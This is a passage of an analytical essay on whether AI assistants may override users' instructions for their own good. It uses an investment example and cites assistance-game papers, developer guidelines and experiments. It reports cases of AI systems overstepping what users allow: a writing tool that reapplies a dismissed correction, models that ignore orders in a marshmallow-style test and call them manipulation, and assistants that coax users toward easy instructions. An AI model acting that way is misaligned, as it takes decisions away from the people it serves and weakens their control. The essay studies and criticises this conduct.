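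*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to language models. Its system generates several guesses at what a user means, simulates the user's answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement is worth the bother. In simulated cooking tasks, the system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason more.

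When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the system often answered first instead of asking. This supports Variant B, in which Dana can reverse the fund purchase for free, less than it seems to, because the simulated users had made ambiguous requests and Dana's was clear. The simulated users were also set up to object when an answer missed their intent, whereas real people often leave things as they are.

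Corrections can also fail completely. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two block shapes. Only a block on the side suits the shape she wants, but a block on the side or on top would suit the other. A side block is therefore at most twice as likely to come from someone who wants her shape as from someone who wants the other. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, even a side block leaves its confidence above one half, and it will complete that shape whatever she does.

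The proposed remedy is a robot that expects the person to choose her moves to tell it something. Because she could have put the block on top, putting it on the side becomes a message, and the robot can identify her goal at once. This is much closer to how people treat instructions. But she has control only because the robot finds the message convincing, so she still lacks the control that a command would give her.

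### Whether preferences are the right target

Assistance games assume that a person has a definite utility function for the machine to discover, meaning a scale that ranks all her options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure *which* utility function she has is different from being unsure whether she has one. It draws on Berlin's view that some values have no common measure.

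This matters if Dana is torn between her brother and her house deposit. The assistant's 60 percent would then be a probability about a ranking that doesn't exist. Her instruction wouldn't be evidence of an earlier preference either, because she would be making up her mind by giving it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly against using preferences as the target of alignment. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and revise them as they learn. An AI system can allow for some of this by aiming at informed preferences. But preferences also change when people take up a new way of life or adapt to bad circumstances. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the system can't determine which to serve by getting more information.

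They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what a user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. The assistant still has to learn her preferences, but they alone no longer determine what it should do.

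That describes Variant A fairly well. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also write that a person's values "can take priority over their immediate requests and preferences." An assistant that thinks Dana values security above all could cite this to justify buying the fund. Their proposal therefore doesn't protect her instruction unless the agreed standards make instructions about a person's own affairs final. The proposal allows such a rule, whereas a pure assistance game treats every instruction only as more evidence of what the person wants.

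### A machine that values being obeyed

A defender of assistance games can reply that Dana probably cares about having her instructions followed, so a good model of her values will include this. Or the developer could reward the machine for obeying. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a related design in which an AI agent chooses between acting and asking. The agent's reason to accept oversight comes from the rewards it has learned rather than from uncertainty about what people want.

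Suppose that after the person refuses, the machine still assigns an 80 percent probability to the action being good. If a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, acting anyway is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and obeying is worth 0. If the developer adds a bonus of 8 for obeying, the machine obeys. But if the stakes rise from 10 to 100, acting is worth 60 and the machine overrides her. A larger bonus only raises the stakes at which this happens. The bonus therefore gives her refusal more weight but doesn't guarantee that the machine will obey, and she has the least control over the decisions with the highest stakes.

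The developer could make the bonus infinite, or rank obedience above all other values and use those only to break ties. Then no forecast about what is good for Dana could override her instruction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) refers to this kind of ranking in its title. With non-Archimedean utilities, there may be no amount of one good that outweighs another.

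But giving obedience absolute priority goes too far in other ways. If Dana tells the assistant to invest her neighbor's money, it should refuse, but this rule would require it to obey. Groll's structurally decisive will excludes considerations about Dana's own good, not her neighbor's rights. Ranking obedience first also causes trouble whenever the assistant is slightly unsure what she meant. Any tiny increase in the chance of obeying correctly would outweigh every other consideration, so the assistant might keep asking her to confirm the same order forever.

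Following instructions is also different from trying to follow as many as possible. A machine that scores points for each instruction it follows has a reason to coax its user into giving easy ones, or to disobey one today if that means it can follow ten tomorrow.

A better design treats Dana's instruction as a limit on what the assistant may do. *Position* (2026) proposes this structure for other purposes. Under its proposal, an AI system should try to solve the user's problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful, even if breaking those limits would give a better result. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly places the assistance game inside a mandate that limits what the system may do. Dana's assistant could use its forecasts to warn her and to choose how to carry out her instruction, but not to choose something she has ruled out.

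This can give her will the structural role that Groll describes, even if the developer adopted the rule because customers are better off with it, as long as the assistant doesn't reopen that question each time. A developer can test for this by raising the forecast and the stakes while keeping the instruction the same. If the assistant switches to the fund at some point, it was only weighing her instruction against other considerations.

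### Interpreting an instruction and overriding it

Some people will object that literal obedience fails users too, as it failed Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Milli and colleagues mention "Do What I Mean" software, which has corrected programmers' slips since the 1970s, and point out that a car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. If every instruction needs interpreting, the line between treating it as a command and treating it as evidence may seem to disappear.

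An assistant can use evidence to work out what Dana told it to do or what would be best for her. Suppose she tells it to invest in her brother's bakery, and he owns two. Her past messages may show which one she meant. Her dislike of risk may show that she would regret investing in either, but it is very little evidence of which one she meant. The mathematics of the assistance game works for both questions, with her meaning as the hidden quantity in the first and her reflective preference in the second.

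A practical test is to imagine asking her afterwards whether the assistant did what she meant. If it interpreted her correctly, she will say, "Yes, that's what I meant." If it overrode her but was right about her preferences, she may say, "No, but I'm glad you did it." Only the first reply shows that it followed her instruction. In the Minecraft example, a player who broke one block could say that she meant the whole wall to be lower.

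Some cases fall in between. In an example from *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), a user asks for a trip for his wife and children that avoids crowded places. His request implies that the activities should suit a family. If he later says something that conflicts with this, the model can ask him what he wants rather than simply add unsuitable activities. Dana's instructions conflict more openly if the £10,000 is the house deposit she has said she won't risk. Her request for the bakery stake may be a deliberate exception, or she may have forgotten what she said earlier. She gave both instructions, so an assistant that chooses between them isn't simply preferring its own judgment.

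*ConInstruct* (2025) classifies language models' responses to conflicting instructions by whether the model ignores the conflict, asks about it, or points it out but resolves it itself. For Dana's deposit, asking is clearly best because she can settle the matter in one message. But models may rarely ask unprompted. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *Position, Role or Label?* that 14 open-weight models flagged a conflict or hedged about it in at most 2.92 percent of the relevant replies.

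A flexible enough interpreter can read anything into an instruction. It might say that Dana "really" meant to provide for her future, and that the fund does this better. Dana should therefore be able to settle the question with her reply. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) allows a machine to object to a command but calls for a chain of command through which the user can overrule the objection. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) includes the example of a writing tool that corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the correction. The paper describes disobedience guided by an assistance game as "cooperative value negotiation."

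When the writing tool first suggests its correction, it may be helping the user say what he meant. Once he has seen the suggestion and rejected it, pressing it further is no longer interpretation. If the assistant asks Dana whether she really means the bakery and she says yes, her meaning is clear. The assistant may still be 67 percent confident that she would prefer the fund on reflection, but that is now a reason to think she is making a mistake, not that she asked for something else.

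## What AI developers prescribe, and how models and users behave

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a document about how their models should behave. Both companies use these documents in training, so the wording affects what the models do. If Dana confirms that she means the bakery, OpenAI wants its models to accept her answer.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and set the goal of maximizing users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, built around five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*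 (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That can differ from doing what they ask, for example when a student just wants the answer.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an OpenAI passage about users who may come to regret their instructions. OpenAI criticizes models that follow instructions only literally, but also any model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. Such a model substitutes its own judgment for the person's, "risking paternalism or worse." OpenAI wants models to consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might decide "as a decision the user has already made."

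This is close to Shiffrin's view and shares its language of substituting judgment. It permits Variant A, in which the assistant warns Dana and then buys the bakery stake, and rules out Variant B, in which it buys the fund instead. It also seems to rule out Variant D, in which the assistant buys the stake only because its revised prediction favors it, so the prediction still determines what the assistant buys.

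In Variant C, Dana hasn't given an instruction. Mowshowitz reports that models should check with the user when they see an opportunity she might want, and a £10,000 investment is surely big enough to ask about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says models acting for people must sometimes fill in details themselves, and should favor reversible steps proportionate to the task. That guidance might allow moving a spare £40 into the fund.

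The user's decision overrides only the model's own opinion of what is good for her. OpenAI also has hard rules that users can't override, some of which concern direct physical harm, so a user's decision to risk her life may carry less weight than a decision to risk her savings. Developers who build applications can set limits too. If the firm behind Dana's assistant let it trade only index funds, she couldn't override that limit, but the assistant still wouldn't have permission to buy a fund she didn't ask for.

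Many of OpenAI's other rules are defaults that users can change. Dana could ask for an assistant that argues harder for her long-term goals. Laukkonen and colleagues think people should be free to choose either this kind of assistant or one that simply follows instructions.

As part of its reasoning, OpenAI said in March 2026 that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses the models. This argument is about OpenAI's power rather than users' right to decide, but it would apply even if the models had excellent judgment.

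Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since waiting an hour usually does little harm. A harder case is a user who has heard the warning, thought about it and repeated the instruction. The passage implies that the model should comply, but it also lets the model raise concerns "when appropriate," which leaves open how often it may do so. On Quong's account, repeated reminders can be paternalistic even if the model always complies in the end.

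### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced *Claude's Constitution*, a document that gives the company's reasons as well as its instructions. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and treats it as the final authority on what the company wants Claude to be.

In its January 2026 text, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to pay attention to the goals behind them. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term well-being. This "purview" is much like Shiffrin's sphere of legitimate agency, and Anthropic, like Shiffrin, has no general rule for where it ends.

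In ordinary work, Anthropic wants Claude to behave like a good professional, who speaks up when a plan seems mistaken but respects the client's final decision. But if someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. In Groll's terms, the person's will is structurally decisive in the first case, where it is more than one consideration among several. In the second it is at most substantially decisive, because a serious enough danger could outweigh it.

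Anthropic could reply that the second case is about Claude's own participation. A mountain guide can decline to lead a client up an icy route without claiming authority over whether she climbs it. That's fair, but a guide who declines purely for the client's good is still paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, and a client who can't find another guide may have to give up the climb.

Dana's investment is more like ordinary work, so Claude should warn her and then buy the stake. If Claude did decline, it should say so, because Anthropic wants it to tell people what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

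Anthropic does appeal to idealized preferences when it discusses dependence on Claude. People can rely on Claude to write code, for example, but it matters whether they would endorse this on reflection, since some want to learn to program. Predicting what users would endorse is meant to limit Claude's influence over them, but it could still go wrong if Claude insisted on teaching someone who had asked only for a working program.

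Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version of the Model Spec. OpenAI had said in March that such gaps can arise when training lags behind revisions, accidentally teaches the wrong behavior, or misses unusual situations. It also said that a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

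### Whether models obey when disobeying pays more

*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow a user's instruction when another option offers a larger reward. It adapts the marshmallow experiment, in which children choose between one marshmallow now and two later. Each trial lasts up to 15 cycles, and in each cycle the model answers "take" or "wait."

In the first test, taking earns one marshmallow and waiting until the end earns two, but the user orders the model to take. Bühler and colleagues call a model exploitable if it obeys. In the second test, a model that takes in the first cycle gets one marshmallow per cycle, or 15 in all, while waiting until the end earns three. This time the user orders the model to wait, and people can stop a model that obeys. Bühler and colleagues ran each test 20 times on each of 12 models.

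Seven models mostly obeyed in both tests. Their first explanation mentioned the instruction in 265 of the 268 trials in which they obeyed. Claude Opus 4.6 never took when told to take, and waited only once when told to wait. It called the instruction a test or a manipulation in 11 of the 19 trials in which it took despite being told to wait. GPT-5-mini also resisted in both tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited in every trial of both tests. They accepted a worse payoff when the user told them to hold back, but not when the user told them to act. The remaining model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, always took when told to. When told to wait, it often waited for 14 cycles and then took in the last one, apparently because it treated the session as over.

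The response to an order to stop changed in a single release, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Bühler and colleagues think this reflects design decisions, and suggest that Anthropic may have been training its models to fit the constitution. Anthropic has since released newer models.

The instruction seems to determine what the seven obedient models do. But the rewards in each test were always the same size, so we don't know whether a bigger reward would have changed their behavior. That makes it hard to tell whether these models treat instructions as commands or just give them a lot of weight. The number of trials was also small, so a model that obeys 20 times out of 20 might have a true rate as low as 83 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence interval.

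A bigger problem for our purposes is that the marshmallows go to the model. The user in this scenario has nothing to lose, although Bühler and colleagues say that a model that resists can protect the user from a worse outcome. A model that disobeys to get more marshmallows isn't acting for the user's good, so it doesn't meet the benevolence condition. The experiment is therefore some evidence about how much authority instructions have, but not about whether models are paternalistic.

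The first test also lets the model disobey only by waiting, which both refuses the order and earns the model more. Dana's assistant can disobey either by leaving her money alone or by buying the fund. The results for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are compatible with either kind of disobedience. A test closer to Dana's case would give the payoff to the user and let the model follow the order, do nothing, or carry out an option the user had turned down.

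### What users ask Claude to decide

Some users want an assistant to make decisions they might do better to make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, using software that analyzes conversations without showing them to the researchers. They counted conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, and ones in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions that depended on their own values.

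Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations that could seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or under 1,500 in the whole sample. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Problems were more common when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and it wrote complete messages, including emojis, and told users when to send them. A few later regretted sending what Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me."

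These users asked for the messages, so Claude wasn't overriding them. On Groll's account, their requests authorized the help. Claude would have been more paternalistic if it had refused because it thought they should learn to write their own love letters.

The regrets support the idea that people's requests can differ from what they would later endorse. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as moderately or severely problematic, so training a model only to win approval could make the problem worse. These findings are a good reason not to treat immediate approval as proof that an assistant has served someone well. They don't show that the assistant's forecast of what the person would want is more accurate, or that the assistant may act on that forecast without asking.

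Among conversations that users rated, problematic ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started giving feedback.

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by results. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really hers, or the actions she takes, or others take on her behalf, don't fit her values. By this definition, Variant B might not disempower Dana if the fund fits her values better than the bakery does. They warn that an AI risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, however good its intentions. But their definition doesn't depend on who made the decision, so it can't account for Groll's complaint when the forecast is right.

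### What people accept, and how they decide for others

People may object to an assistant acting alone even if they don't feel that this reduces their autonomy. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 participants responded to assistants with different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. The participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action, although they didn't always think it reduced their autonomy.

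This may not count against the liberty view, even though people apparently have a complaint that isn't about losing autonomy. They may have worried that the assistant would make mistakes, or they may have lost some control without noticing. Mihale-Wilson is concerned about the second possibility and wants designers to keep the line between help and interference visible to users.

Surveys like this can't settle what paternalism is, since people can accept something and still call it paternalistic, as many do with seat-belt laws. If 90 percent of customers liked the idea of Variant B, a developer would have a reason to offer it as an option, and perhaps some evidence that Dana would agree to it. But she might still not have agreed, and the assistant might still have replaced her judgment with its own.

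For an experiment reported in *Free to Fail?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues recruited participants from the general US population. The participants could intervene when someone else was mistaken about the available options and about to choose something that didn't fit that person's own preferences. A large majority were willing to provide the missing information, but only a minority were willing to take away the choice.

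This is much like the difference between Variants A and B. Taking away the choice would have given the other person what they preferred, yet most participants wouldn't do it. Many people therefore seem to care about who makes a decision as well as whether it turns out right. The pattern was similar whether or not people were to blame for their mistake. Quong's account suggests a difference here, because a mistake may reflect badly on someone's ability only if they are to blame for it. But participants were deciding whether to intervene, not whether intervening would be insulting, so the result isn't direct evidence against Quong.

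In an experiment reported in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels had some participants decide which payments others could choose from. A more patient choice meant waiting longer for more money. These participants often removed the impatient options, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that this was good for the other person.

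They acted as if they wanted other people to live up to their own ideals. Protecting others from the temptation of immediate cash doesn't fully explain their choices, because they also removed impatient options when all the payments were in the future. Nor did they seem to be removing the options they themselves had trouble resisting.

The two experiments' results may differ because participants in Bartling and colleagues' study could point to a factual mistake and correct it. Someone who prefers £50 now to £60 next month need not have any facts wrong, so there may be nothing to correct. When people can't find a factual mistake, they may be quicker to treat a difference in taste as a mistake.

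Developers could build the same habit into an assistant by accident. Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback still plays a central part in training. If the people who rate an assistant's financial advice are all careful savers, the assistant may learn to assume that any sensible customer would choose the fund on reflection, and then assume the same about Dana.
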